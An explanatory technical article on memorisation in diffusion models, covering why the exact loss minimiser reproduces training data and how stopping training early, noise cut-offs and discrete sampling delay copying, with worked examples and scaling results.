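# How early stopping, coarse sampling and stochastic gradient training limit memorisation in diffusion models

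## Why would a perfectly trained diffusion model copy its training data?

A diffusion model is a generative model, a program that learns from examples (most often images) and produces new ones of the same sort. Developers add random noise to real examples and train a neural network to recover the originals. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and apply the network many times, removing a little noise each time. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues built the first such models in 2015 using ideas from nonequilibrium thermodynamics, and diffusion models now produce images, video, sound and protein structures.

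The function that minimises a diffusion model's training loss can be written down exactly, and a sampler that follows it faithfully returns only training examples. As Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) state in their survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, a perfectly trained model would reproduce its training set. Real models mostly produce new samples, although researchers have extracted some training images from deployed systems. Real training or sampling must therefore depart from this ideal in a way that limits copying. Some of the departure comes from the network's architecture and limited capacity, and the rest comes from choices about optimisation and sampling. When such a choice limits overfitting without a penalty added to the loss for that purpose, researchers call the effect implicit regularisation.

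### Adding noise and taking it away

The forward process is the corrupting half of the method, and it involves no learning. In a common version, a clean example y becomes, at diffusion time t,

x_t = e^(−t) y + √(1 − e^(−2t)) z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise, drawn separately for every pixel. At t = 0 the example is clean, and by t = 5 less than 1% of its amplitude survives. Dividing through by e^(−t) gives a simpler form, x = y + σz with σ = √(e^(2t) − 1), in which the standard deviation σ of the noise tells how far the process has gone. A diffusion time of 0.01, for instance, corresponds to σ of about 0.14. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, work with this second form, which keeps the formulas short.

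The reverse process turns noise back into data. At every noise level, it makes a noisy point more probable by moving it in the direction of the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density of the noised data. The population score is the score of the true data distribution after noising, and a sampler that had it could draw new examples from that distribution. The empirical score is the score of the n training examples after noising. Nobody knows the population score for photographs or proteins, so developers have to learn from the training set and hope to approximate the population score better than the empirical score does.

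Scores and denoising are two views of one thing. Let D(x; σ) be the best estimate of the clean example given the noisy point x, where "best" means smallest average squared error. Then the score equals (D(x; σ) − x)/σ², an identity that statisticians call Tweedie's formula. It points from the noisy point towards the estimate of the clean one. A deterministic sampler that lowers the noise from σ to σ′ in a single simple step moves the point to

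x′ = (σ′/σ) x + (1 − σ′/σ) D(x; σ),

which is a weighted average of the current point and the denoiser's output. Halving the noise takes the point halfway to the estimate. Perfect sampling is the limit of infinitely many tiny steps of this kind. Stochastic samplers also inject fresh noise at each step; run perfectly, they pass through the same distributions.

### The loss and its only minimiser

The standard training objective goes by the name of denoising score matching. For training examples y₁, …, yₙ and a noise level σ it is

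L(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_z ‖D(yᵢ + σz; σ) − yᵢ‖²,

averaged over noise levels with some choice of weights. Many implementations have the network predict the noise z instead of the clean example. Given x and σ, either one determines the other, so this changes only the weighting. The expectation over z matters more than it may seem to. As Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, point out, practitioners draw fresh noise at every training step, so the optimiser works on this averaged loss and never on a fixed list of noisy images.

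To find the minimiser, fix a noise level and a noisy point x. Any of the n training examples could have produced x, some more plausibly than others. The probability that it came from yᵢ is

wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/2σ²).

The point x contributes to the loss in proportion to Σᵢ wᵢ(x) ‖D(x) − yᵢ‖². A weighted sum of squared distances has exactly one lowest point, the weighted mean, so the best possible denoiser is D*(x; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ. Tweedie's formula then gives the corresponding score,

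Σᵢ wᵢ(x) (yᵢ − x)/σ².

This is the empirical score. It pulls x towards all the training examples at once, but near ones pull far harder than distant ones because the weights, known as softmax weights, fall off exponentially in squared distance. Differentiating the log-density of the noised training set, which is a mixture of n Gaussians, gives the same expression. *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the empirical score is the only minimiser among all square-integrable functions, apart from differences on sets of probability zero.

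As σ shrinks, the softmax concentrates all its weight on the nearest training example. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) likens sampling with the exact minimiser to nearest-neighbour retrieval. When Farghly and colleagues used the formula itself in place of a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, the samples were pictures from the set. Li and colleagues proved a theorem, restated by Wu and colleagues, that if the forward process runs long enough and the reverse process ends close enough to zero noise, the distribution of samples comes arbitrarily close to a slightly blurred version of the training set. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note that sampling with the empirical score copies the training data unless n grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Even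 a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, so collecting more data hardly helps.

### Two training points

The smallest interesting training set has two numbers in it, +1 and −1. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, used it to study how a sampler settles on one outcome, and it is simple enough to work by hand. The two weights are proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) and exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²). Their ratio is exp(2x/σ²), and the weighted mean comes out as

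D*(x; σ) = tanh(x/σ²).

At the noisy point x = 0.2, the denoiser returns about 0.05 when σ = 2. That much noise could easily have carried either training point, −1 or +1, to 0.2, so the weights are nearly equal (47.5% and 52.5%) and the best estimate is close to the average of the two points. When σ = 0.3, the denoiser returns about 0.98, because the formula assigns x almost entirely to +1 even though it is close to the middle of the gap.

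For comparison, suppose the two numbers came from a standard normal distribution, which has the same mean and variance as the pair. The best denoiser for that distribution is x/(1 + σ²). It returns 0.04 at σ = 2, which is very close to the answer for the pair, and 0.18 at σ = 0.3, which is far from it. The table shows two samplers with the same starting point, one using each denoiser. Both halve the noise at every step until the last, when they reduce it to zero.

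| Noise σ | x with the empirical score | Estimate tanh(x/σ²) | x with the population score | Estimate x/(1 + σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.125 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1.00 | | 0.08 | |

The two paths agree to two decimals down to σ = 1. Below that they diverge, and one ends on a training point while the other ends at 0.08, a value that appears nowhere in the data. The change at σ = 1 does not depend on the starting point. Ambrogioni (2023), in *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models*, looks for the resting points of the reverse process, where the estimate equals x and the pull is zero. These points satisfy x = tanh(x/σ²). When σ is above 1, the only solution is x = 0. Once σ drops below 1, two more solutions branch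 off from zero and move towards −1 and +1, and zero becomes unstable, so even the slightest push sends a point to one side or the other.

The tanh in the two-point example also appears more generally. According to *Score Shocks* (2026), the score near any regular boundary between two clusters of probability is a smooth background plus a layer of exactly this shape. With many training examples, this layer becomes steep at low noise at every boundary between one example's region and the next.

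So copying is decided when the noise is low compared with the distances between training examples, which are large for images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, observe that in high dimension the exact formula commits to a training example very early in the reverse process. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, derive bounds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, on a scale where Karras and colleagues set the standard deviation of the data to 0.5. Averaged over 20 sampled images, these bounds guarantee with probability 0.95 that one example holds more than 95% of the weight once σ is below 2.25.

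Trained networks follow the formula only partly. Dodson and colleagues compared it with a network trained on the same 1,000 images, using noisy versions of unseen test images. The formula almost always returned a near-copy of a training image once σ was below 0.3. The network did so most often at intermediate noise, in about 26% of cases for σ between 1.1 and 5.3, and almost never at very low noise. Yet full sampling runs with this network ended in copies 92.2% of the time. The researchers then replaced it, for one band of noise levels at a time, with a second network that was trained on all 50,000 images and did not copy. Replacing it for σ between 0.14 and 8.4 reduced copying to zero, but replacing it only above or only below that band left the rate above 90%. So in a real network, intermediate noise levels can determine whether a sample becomes a copy, and by the time σ is tiny the sample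 is already close to a training image. The experiment used one small data set, but 256 samples per condition are enough to detect a drop from 92.2% to zero.

### Why a perfect fit does harm here

In most of machine learning, a perfect fit to the training data is not a problem. Supervised learning fits a function to pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and a large network can usually match every pair exactly. Infinitely many functions do this, because the loss does not constrain the function between the training inputs. Some of them also give good predictions there, and training often finds one. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and it is now a central part of the explanation for why very large networks predict well on new data.

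Denoising score matching leaves no such freedom. Gaussian noise can move a training example anywhere, so the loss determines the best output at every point and noise level, and only one function minimises it. That function is also bad for generating new samples. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, conclude that neither classical learning theory nor benign overfitting can account for diffusion models, because a model that fully memorises its training data cannot generate new samples. They add that the loss cannot reach zero even at its minimum. In the two-point example, at σ = 2 and x = 0.2, the clean value is +1 or −1 at nearly even odds, so even the best estimate has a mean squared error of about 0.998.

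The uniqueness argument assumes that the loss's expectation is taken exactly, but in practice training estimates it from a finite number of samples. The loss specifies an answer at every point, weighted by how often noise lands there. With σ = 0.002, the midpoint between +1 and −1 lies 500 standard deviations from either of them, so no training run will ever draw a noisy point there. The network's output in that region depends on how it extends what it learned elsewhere. Dodson and colleagues give this thin coverage as the reason their memorising network stopped resembling the formula at low noise.

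### Telling copies from new samples

Marion and Wu split generalisation in diffusion models into two requirements, novelty and fidelity. Novelty means that samples are not copies of training examples, and fidelity means that they follow the true distribution. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity. Replaying the training set gives high fidelity, but none of the samples are new.

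The usual test for copying divides the distance from a generated sample to its nearest training example by the distance to its second-nearest, and counts the sample as a copy if the ratio is below 1/3. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, took this criterion from Yoon and colleagues and kept the threshold because it agrees well with what people see as a copy. Bonnaire and colleagues and Dodson and colleagues also use it, so their percentages are roughly comparable. The threshold is still a convention. With training points at +1 and −1, every sample between 0.5 and 2 would count as a copy of +1, which is generous. But if a training set holds two near-identical versions of a picture, the test can miss a replica, because the replica is about equally close to both and the ratio is near 1. Marion and Wu instead flag a sample when its similarity to some training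 image exceeds 0.6 in the feature space of a network built for copy detection.

Using the distance test, Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 samples from a model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. When they trained on only 1,000 images, for ten times the usual number of passes through the data, more than 90% of the samples were copies. An ordinary network can therefore come to behave like the exact minimiser.

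The standard measure of fidelity is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes generated and real images through an image classifier called Inception, summarises each set of internal features by its mean and covariance, and computes the distance between the two summaries. A lower FID is better. Karras and colleagues reached 1.79 on CIFAR-10, a record at the time, by comparing 50,000 generated images with all the available real ones.

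FID barely detects copying. In the two-point example, a model that returns +1 and −1 equally often has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as the normal distribution behind the data, so a Fréchet distance computed on those raw numbers would be zero. Similarly, for images, Gu and colleagues report near-optimal FID for models that copy a large share of their training data. Measuring against held-out images doesn't help, since training and test images come from the same distribution. Marion and Wu followed models as they went from generating new samples to generating copies, and saw little or no difference between the distance to the training set and the distance to the test set. Any claim that a training or sampling choice prevents copying therefore needs a test for copying alongside FID.

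### Where real systems fall short of the ideal

Developers train the network by gradient descent rather than solving for the minimiser directly. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In stochastic gradient descent, the program estimates this direction from a batch, which is a small random subset of the training examples. The learning rate sets how far each adjustment goes. Each adjustment is called an optimiser step, and training time τ is the number of steps taken so far.

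The literature uses "early stopping" for two different practices, one in training time τ and the other in diffusion time t. Bonnaire and colleagues, like Marion and Wu, mean that the developer halts the optimiser before the training loss reaches its minimum, which changes the function the network learns. Farghly and colleagues, like Mirafzali and Marinescu, mean that the sampler halts the reverse process at a small diffusion time ε above zero, where the data still contain a little noise. This leaves the network unchanged. Because a team can do either without the other, we call the first "stopping training early" and the second "ending denoising early".

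Farghly and colleagues conclude from the copying result that real models, since they produce new data, must either leave the loss incompletely minimised or sample imperfectly. Incomplete minimisation is plausible because the ideal denoiser becomes very steep at low noise. Midway between the two training points its slope is 1/σ², which is 0.25 at σ = 2, about 11 at σ = 0.3 and 250,000 at σ = 0.002. A network has to reproduce that steepness between neighbouring examples to match the formula. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that networks tend to learn something smoother than this "spiky" target. How long the optimiser runs, how large its steps are and how noisy its gradients are can all affect how close the network gets to the ideal slope.

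The noise cut-off is a second departure from the ideal, which developers adopted to avoid the region where the score becomes irregular. A small cut-off does little by itself to prevent copying. The lowest nonzero noise level in the sampler of Karras and colleagues is 0.002, and a perfect sampler following the empirical score down to that level would return +1 or −1 with an error in the third decimal place. A cut-off can affect novelty only if it is much larger or is combined with an imperfectly learned score.

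Finally, sampling takes place in discrete steps. Karras and colleagues evaluate the network 35 times per image, and each step adds some error relative to the smooth path. In an extreme case, this error can produce new values. A sampler that jumps from σ = 2 straight to zero lands on the denoiser's output, so from x = 0.2 it returns 0.05, a new value, even when it follows the empirical score exactly. Over many starting points, though, this sampler's outputs spread a little less than half as widely as the true distribution, which is a considerable loss of fidelity.

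## Does stopping training early prevent copying?

Gradient descent takes many steps to approach the steep function that returns training examples. If the network produces good images well before then, a developer can stop training in between and get a model that generates good images without copying. In 2025, two groups independently found such an interval, and both found that the training time before copying starts grows in proportion to the number of training examples, n.

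The interval begins at the generalisation time τ_gen, the number of optimiser steps samples take to reach good quality. It ends at the memorisation time τ_mem, when copying begins. Some researchers instead define τ_mem as the point where the loss on training examples separates from the loss on unseen ones, somewhat before the first copies appear.

### Faces

Bonnaire and colleagues trained on sets of 128 to 32,768 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, which they cropped to 32 × 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. They used a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions, with 4 million parameters. They trained it using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients, in batches of 512 images, or the whole set if it was smaller. At each of 40 points during a run, they generated 10,000 images, computed the FID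 against unseen faces and counted copies with the distance-ratio test.

The FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. It then stayed flat for a while, and the samples contained no copies. Copies appeared after that, starting later for larger training sets. The researchers divided each copy curve by its final value and plotted it against τ/n, the number of steps per training image. The curves for different n coincided and began to rise at about 300, so τ_mem is roughly 300n in this set-up.

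A developer can use these two numbers to judge when stopping early can work. They are equal when 300n = 100,000, which gives n ≈ 330. With fewer faces, copying starts before quality has settled, so there is no good moment to stop. With 1,024 faces, the safe window runs from 100,000 to about 307,000 steps. A model trained on that many faces had an FID of 35.1 and no copies after 190,000 steps, but by 1.62 million steps 47.2% of its samples were copies. With 32,768 faces, copying would start near 10 million steps, almost a hundred times τ_gen. Training for that long would take about ten days on the two GPUs the team used, and the model would train on each photograph about 150,000 times.

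The evidence is weaker for the largest training set. That run ended at 11 million steps, when the training and test losses were still close together. This supports a very late onset of copying, but the run ended too near the predicted time to test the factor of 300 at this size. The set also contains about 33.5 million pixel values, eight times the number of parameters in the network, so limited capacity may also have held back copying.

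The proportionality doesn't depend on the exact threshold the researchers used to define a copy, since thresholds above and below 1/3 gave the same scaling. It also held for artificial data drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians in eight dimensions. Because the researchers knew the true distribution of this data, they could measure how far the model's distribution was from it. The distance fell almost to zero, stayed there, and rose again when copying began, at a time proportional to n. So in that experiment, training for too long made the model's distribution less accurate as well as making the model copy its training data.

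### Larger networks and text

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) made it much harder to argue that a network with 4 million parameters avoids copying because it is too small to store its training images. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. The largest of these sets contains about 50 million pixel values, a tenth of the parameter count. They trained every model for 262,144 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

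At first the training loss and the validation loss (the loss on images held out of training) fell together. Then they separated, and copies began to accumulate. The training time before this split grew roughly in proportion to the training set size, n. By the end of training, the copy rate ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones, so these networks had the capacity to copy. Yet when training on 16,384 images was stopped at τ_mem, the model produced no copies among 32,768 samples.

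That model's FID was 5.4, well above the 1.79 that Karras and colleagues reached with three times as many training images. Favero and colleagues measured FID against all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, training and test together. It was lowest at about τ_mem, just before the model began copying, and rose afterwards because a model that reproduces 16,384 training images has less variety in its output than the full set of 60,000.

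The same team repeated the experiment with text, using a masked diffusion model called MD4. Its forward process replaces characters with a mask symbol instead of adding Gaussian noise, and the network learns to fill in the originals. A model that minimised its training loss exactly would again reproduce the training set. The researchers trained a version with about 165 million parameters on between 64 and 1,024 sequences of 256 characters each from text8, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. They then compared each generated sequence with the closest training sequence and counted the matching characters.

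The model improved on unseen text for a while, then its validation loss rose suddenly and it began to reproduce training passages with a few wrong letters. τ_mem again grew linearly with n. This is useful evidence because the type of data, the corruption process and the architecture (a transformer, like those in chatbots) all differed from those in the face experiments. However, the largest training set held only 262,144 characters, about as many as a short novel, and nobody would expect a model to learn good English from so little text. The experiment shows that the delay carries over to text, but leaves open whether a text model stopped early writes well.

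### Two models trained on different faces

Counting copies can only detect near-replicas, so it can miss subtler ways in which a model depends on its particular training images. Favero and colleagues tested for such dependence with a method that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had applied to fully trained models. They trained one network on each of two sets of 2,048 CelebA faces with no photograph in common. At many checkpoints, they generated images from both networks using the same starting noise and the same random numbers throughout sampling.

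With all the randomness fixed, the final image depends only on the network. Before τ_mem, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same face, so they must have computed nearly the same score along those paths, although they were trained on images of different people. The empirical scores of the two training sets differ strongly at low noise, so neither network can have closely matched the empirical score of its own training set during this period. After τ_mem, the faces drifted apart, and each network's images increasingly resembled its own training set.

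Agreement between the two networks is evidence of novelty, but weaker evidence of fidelity. Two networks that turned every input into the same average face would agree perfectly and be useless. These two also shared an architecture and a training recipe, so they could have shared the same errors. Favero and colleagues describe the faces at this set size as inconsistent and attribute this to incomplete learning. Still, the test rules out the possibility that a stopped model produces its images mainly by recombining its own training photographs in a way the copy count does not detect.

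### Replications, and a case with no safe window

Several groups reproduced the delay in 2026. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images with Adam and rectified flow, a variant of diffusion in which the network learns to move noise to data along nearly straight paths. When they rescaled training time by n, the loss curves coincided up to the onset of copying. After the onset, copies accumulated more slowly with larger training sets. *Beyond MMSE* (2026), a paper on image restoration, reports a smaller observation about two similar models trained on 5,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their training losses were almost the same at first, but then the model with less data had a rapid drop in loss and began to copy.

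Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, used artificial data so that they could check exactly whether a sample was correct and whether it was new. Each example was a pattern of 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of G pixels, and every group had to contain an even number of black ones. They trained diffusion transformers and recorded when more than 90% of samples first obeyed this rule and when more than 10% first matched a training example exactly. Across 34 combinations of rule and training set size n, the time until copying followed τ_mem ≈ 35 n^1.14. Doubling the data therefore multiplied that time by about 2.2, slightly more than a linear law would give. GPT-type models, which generate one symbol after another, also learned the rule and began copying at separate times.

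The difficulty of the rule had almost no effect on when copying began, but models took much longer to learn harder rules: about 1,000 steps for groups of two pixels, 10,000 for three and 100,000 for four. For groups of six, models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 examples started copying before they had learned the rule, whereas models trained on 4,096 or more learned it. For groups of nine or more, no model learned the rule within a million steps, and most of the correct patterns the models produced were copies.

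So there may be no safe window. Stopping before τ_mem would still prevent copying, but the model would break the rule. The CelebA experiment gave a threshold of about 330 faces, which can't be used to predict the threshold for harder data. Photographs contain regularities that range from easy to hard, from smooth skin to the correct number of fingers, and the parity results suggest that a model stopped early could have learned the easy ones and missed the hard ones.

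### Choosing when to stop

Developers have to infer τ_mem, most commonly from the gap between validation and training loss. In their scaling analysis, Favero and colleagues used the first training step at which this gap exceeded a fixed threshold, and that step grew nearly linearly with n for several thresholds. Bonnaire and colleagues computed both losses at a single low noise level, t = 0.01, and found that the gap consistently opened before copies appeared. Stopping when the gap opens is therefore cautious, and it doesn't require generating samples.

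Stopping when the validation loss begins to rise does not always prevent copying. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained six models on subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with between 128 and 4,096 images at 64 × 64 pixels. By about a million steps, every sample was a copy for all the models except the one trained on the largest subset. The validation loss fell throughout training for all six, so waiting for it to rise would not have prevented the copying. This is weaker evidence against watching the gap between training and validation loss, because the gap can widen while both fall. The training objective also averages over noise levels, which may hide a rise at low noise, where the population and empirical scores differ most.

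Sule and colleagues propose a different signal, the curvature of the loss with respect to the input image. For each image they take the matrix of second derivatives of the denoising loss with respect to the pixels, then square its entries and add them up. With C_train and C_val for the averages over training and validation images, their rule is to stop when

|C_train − C_val| / C_train ≥ ε

for some chosen threshold ε. On greyscale CelebA the two curvatures separated at the step where the copy rate began to accelerate. On ImageNet the timing looks less helpful: the relative gap peaked at around 100,000 steps, when most of the models were already copying, and the validation curvature reached its minimum near the height of copying. A low threshold might still give enough warning, but someone has to choose it, and the best value may differ between data sets.

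FID is a poor guide to when to stop training. Favero and colleagues found in their experiment that it was lowest at τ_mem, while Bonnaire and colleagues found that it was mostly flat across the onset of copying. Marion and Wu found that it fell, rose and fell again during training. They note a similar bump in the CelebA curve for 1,024 faces but saw none in their own ImageNet experiments, and the cause is unknown. A developer who stops at the first minimum may miss a better model, but waiting for the last minimum may lead to copying.

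Generating images and counting the copies measures copying directly. It is also quick for small images: Bonnaire and colleagues needed about an hour to draw all the samples for a run that took 50 hours to train. But the count can miss rare copying. If none of 10,000 samples is a copy, the true copy rate is probably below 0.03% (the 95% upper limit), which still allows up to 300 copies in a million images. The count also can't rise until copying has begun, so the developer needs to have kept earlier checkpoints to go back to.

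The count also misses copying of parts. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained models on 20,000 distinct strings from an artificial grammar that allows more than six billion. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate how often a fair model would produce a substring from the training set by chance. If that happens with probability f, and the model does it with probability q, then their measure of partial memorisation is

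λ = (q − f)/(1 − f).

Suppose 20% of the valid substrings of some kind occur in the training set. A fair model would produce one of them 20% of the time. A model that does so 60% of the time has a λ of 0.5, as though it copied half its substrings and drew the rest fairly.

In experiments by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, λ rose before the models copied any complete string. Around the time copying began, the models also overused the most common building blocks and neglected rare ones. A model trained on 10,000 CelebA faces went through a similar phase, generating faces with increasingly common combinations of attributes before the number of copies began to climb. In the grammar experiments, stopping when the test loss started to rise mostly avoided this phase. But the phase can begin soon after the split, and the researchers warn that a team that saves checkpoints too rarely can train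 into it.

A model can also store an image that it almost never generates. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) test whether an image is stored by giving it to the denoiser at a fixed noise level and repeatedly feeding the output back in. If the image stays close to the original, the model has retained it at that level. The highest such level is the image's critical scale. They added unusual images, each between 1 and 32 times, to a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew 100,000 samples. Only images added about eight times or more appeared among the samples. Using the critical scale, with a threshold that has a 5% false-positive rate, they still flagged 88% of the coloured handwritten digits that never appeared and 26% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

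They found traces of overfitting in the same way. A model trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images produced no detectable copies, but the critical scale still distinguished its training images from unseen ones. Its median critical scale was about 4% of what the exact minimiser would give, compared with 60% for a model trained on 100 images. Such a faint trace hardly matters to someone who wants to avoid publishing replicas. It matters more if the training images are private and outsiders can query the denoiser directly.

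All these signals require monitoring a full run. Using the linear law, a developer can instead set the stopping time in advance by measuring τ_mem on small subsets and scaling it up. Favero and colleagues fitted a power law to their CIFAR-10 models trained on at most 2,048 images, and its prediction of τ_mem for 16,384 images was within 12% of the measured value. If τ_mem grows slightly faster than linearly, as Wang and colleagues found, linear scaling is the safe choice. Their exponent makes τ_mem 10.7 times as long for eight times as much data, so a developer who multiplied by 8 would stop too soon.

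What does not carry over is the constant. The table gives the number of steps per training example at which copying set in.

| Experiment | n | Onset of copying (steps) | Steps per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnaire and colleagues, greyscale CelebA | 128 to 32,768 | about 300n | about 300 |
| Wang and colleagues, parity patterns | 4,096 | about 460,000 (from their fit) | about 110 |
| Favero and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 16,384 | before 262,144 | under 16 |
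| Sule and colleagues, greyscale CelebA | 10,240 | about 100,000 | about 10 |

The values differ by a factor of 30, even between two experiments on greyscale faces of the same size. The optimiser, learning rate and network size all change when copying begins. Batch size may too. Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before copying, but both 2025 teams found that the linear law still held when every step used the whole training set. Until someone explains this conflict, developers should calibrate with the same batch size and other settings as the final run.

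Marion and Wu think the linear law, combined with developers eventually stopping training, largely explains why big models rarely copy. Even at 10 steps per example, a model trained on a billion images could train for 10 billion steps before it began copying, far longer than any realistic training run. The argument is plausible, but it extrapolates the law to a dataset 30,000 times larger than the largest set of photographs in these experiments. It also assumes the images are distinct, and a model can copy an image much sooner if it occurs hundreds of times in the training data.

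## Why does copying start later when there is more data?

Repetition can explain at most part of the linear law. At a fixed batch size, doubling the training set halves how often each photograph appears in a batch, so a network might need twice as many steps to memorise each one. But the law also held when Bonnaire and colleagues put the whole training set in every batch, so that every photograph contributed to every step. Marion and Wu's result on batch size suggests that repetition may still play some part.

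Both 2025 teams, working with different simplified models, trace the delay to the gradient. The training loss is an average over n examples. All n terms push the network towards an adjustment that improves the denoiser near every example, but only one term, with a weight of 1/n, pushes it towards an adjustment that helps only near one photograph. Doubling n halves the push from that one term, so the network takes twice as long to make the adjustment.

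### Fast and slow directions

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. If a model's output is linear in its trainable parameters, its squared-error loss is a quadratic bowl, steep along some axes and shallow along others. Each axis corresponds to a function the model can add to its output, called an eigenmode, and the steepness along that axis is its eigenvalue λ. Under gradient flow, the error along each axis shrinks independently as e^(−λτ), where τ is training time, so the model learns that mode in a time of about 1/λ.

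Suppose one mode has λ = 1 and another has λ = 0.01. At τ = 5, less than 1% of the first mode's error remains, compared with 95% of the second's. The second mode's error doesn't fall below 1% until nearly τ = 500. Stopping training at τ = 5 therefore produces a model that has learned very little of the second mode, although it has learned the first almost completely.

Whether this is useful depends on which functions lie along the steep axes, and in neural networks they are usually the smooth ones. Rahaman and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. At low noise, the empirical score combines a smooth part, close to the population score, with a sharp part that depends on the training examples. In the two-point example at σ = 0.3, the population denoiser has a slope of about 0.9 everywhere, while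 the exact minimiser has a steep step between the points and is almost flat at the points themselves. Spectral bias suggests that a network will fit something like the gentle slope first and the step much later.

That gives the order of learning but not how the delay depends on n, which requires the eigenvalues.

### A network with one trainable layer

Bonnaire and colleagues calculated them for a random-feature model, in a set-up they took from George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*. The data are n vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. A separate small network learns the score at each diffusion time t:

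s(x) = A tanh(Wx/√d) / √p.

The matrix W holds fixed random numbers and turns the input x into p numbers called features. Training changes only the matrix A, which combines the features into an output.

Freezing W makes the output linear in A, so the loss is exactly a quadratic bowl. If A starts at zero, gradient flow has the solution

A(τ) = A_final [I − exp(−2Δ(d/p)Uτ)],

where I is the identity matrix and Δ = 1 − e^(−2t) is the variance of the added noise. U is a p × p matrix that holds the average product of every pair of features, taken over the training examples and the noise. The model learns a mode in a time of about p/(dΔλ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of U. One unit of τ in this theory stands for d²/η optimiser steps, with η the learning rate.

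The speed of learning therefore depends on the eigenvalues of U, which random matrix theory gives when d, n and p are all large. If n is much larger than d, and p is larger than n + d, the eigenvalues fall into separate groups.

| Modes | Number | Eigenvalues | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | d | about p/d | fit the population score |
| Specific to examples | n | s² + v²(1 − √(p/n))² to s² + v²(1 + √(p/n))² | fit the individual training points |
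| Inert | p − n − d | s² | none, if A starts at zero |

One of the team's experiments, with d = 100, p = 6,400 and n = 400, has 100 shared modes, 400 specific to examples and 5,900 that never affect the loss.

The Gaussian equivalence principle explains the groups. In high dimension, the features respond to an input as if they were the sum of a linear part and a remainder that looks like independent random noise. The linear parts for all the examples lie in the same d directions, which give U its d large eigenvalues, whose size doesn't depend on n.

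The remainder differs between examples. One part, with variance v², stays the same when the program draws new diffusion noise, so it acts as a fingerprint of the example. The other part, with variance s², changes with every draw. Each fingerprint enters U as a random vector with a squared length of about v²p, weighted by 1/n because U averages over the examples. If p is much larger than n, these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each produces its own eigenvalue close to v²p/n. If p is only a few times n, the vectors overlap and the eigenvalues spread over the range in the table.

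Bonnaire and colleagues derived the spectrum with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a full mathematical justification. Their equations agree with those that George and colleagues derived more rigorously for data of unit variance.

### From the spectrum to the linear law

The shared modes have eigenvalues of about p/d, so the model learns them in a time of about 1/Δ, which contains neither n nor p. This is τ_gen. For τ_mem, Bonnaire and colleagues use the lower edge of the example-specific group:

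τ_mem = p/(dΔλ_min), with λ_min = s² + v²(1 − √(p/n))².

When p is much larger than n, √(p/n) is much larger than 1 and s² is comparatively small, so λ_min is close to v²p/n. Substituting this gives

τ_mem ≈ n/(dΔv²).

The number of features cancels, and τ_mem is proportional to n. The ratio of τ_mem to τ_gen grows as n/d, so a larger training set leaves a longer interval between τ_gen and τ_mem in which to stop training.

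At moderate p/n, the law is only approximate. If p/n = 16 and s² is neglected, the lower edge is (4 − 1)²v² = 9v². Doubling n reduces p/n to 8 and the lower edge to (2.83 − 1)²v², or about 3.34v². τ_mem therefore rises by a factor of 9/3.34 ≈ 2.7, whereas strict proportionality would give 2. The time for the fastest example-specific mode, which the upper edge gives, rises by a factor of only 1.7. The next table repeats the calculation for other ratios.

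| p/n before and after doubling n | Slowest mode takes longer by | Fastest mode takes longer by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 → 500 | 2.06 | 1.95 |
| 100 → 50 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| 16 → 8 | 2.69 | 1.71 |
| 4 → 2 | 5.83 | 1.54 |

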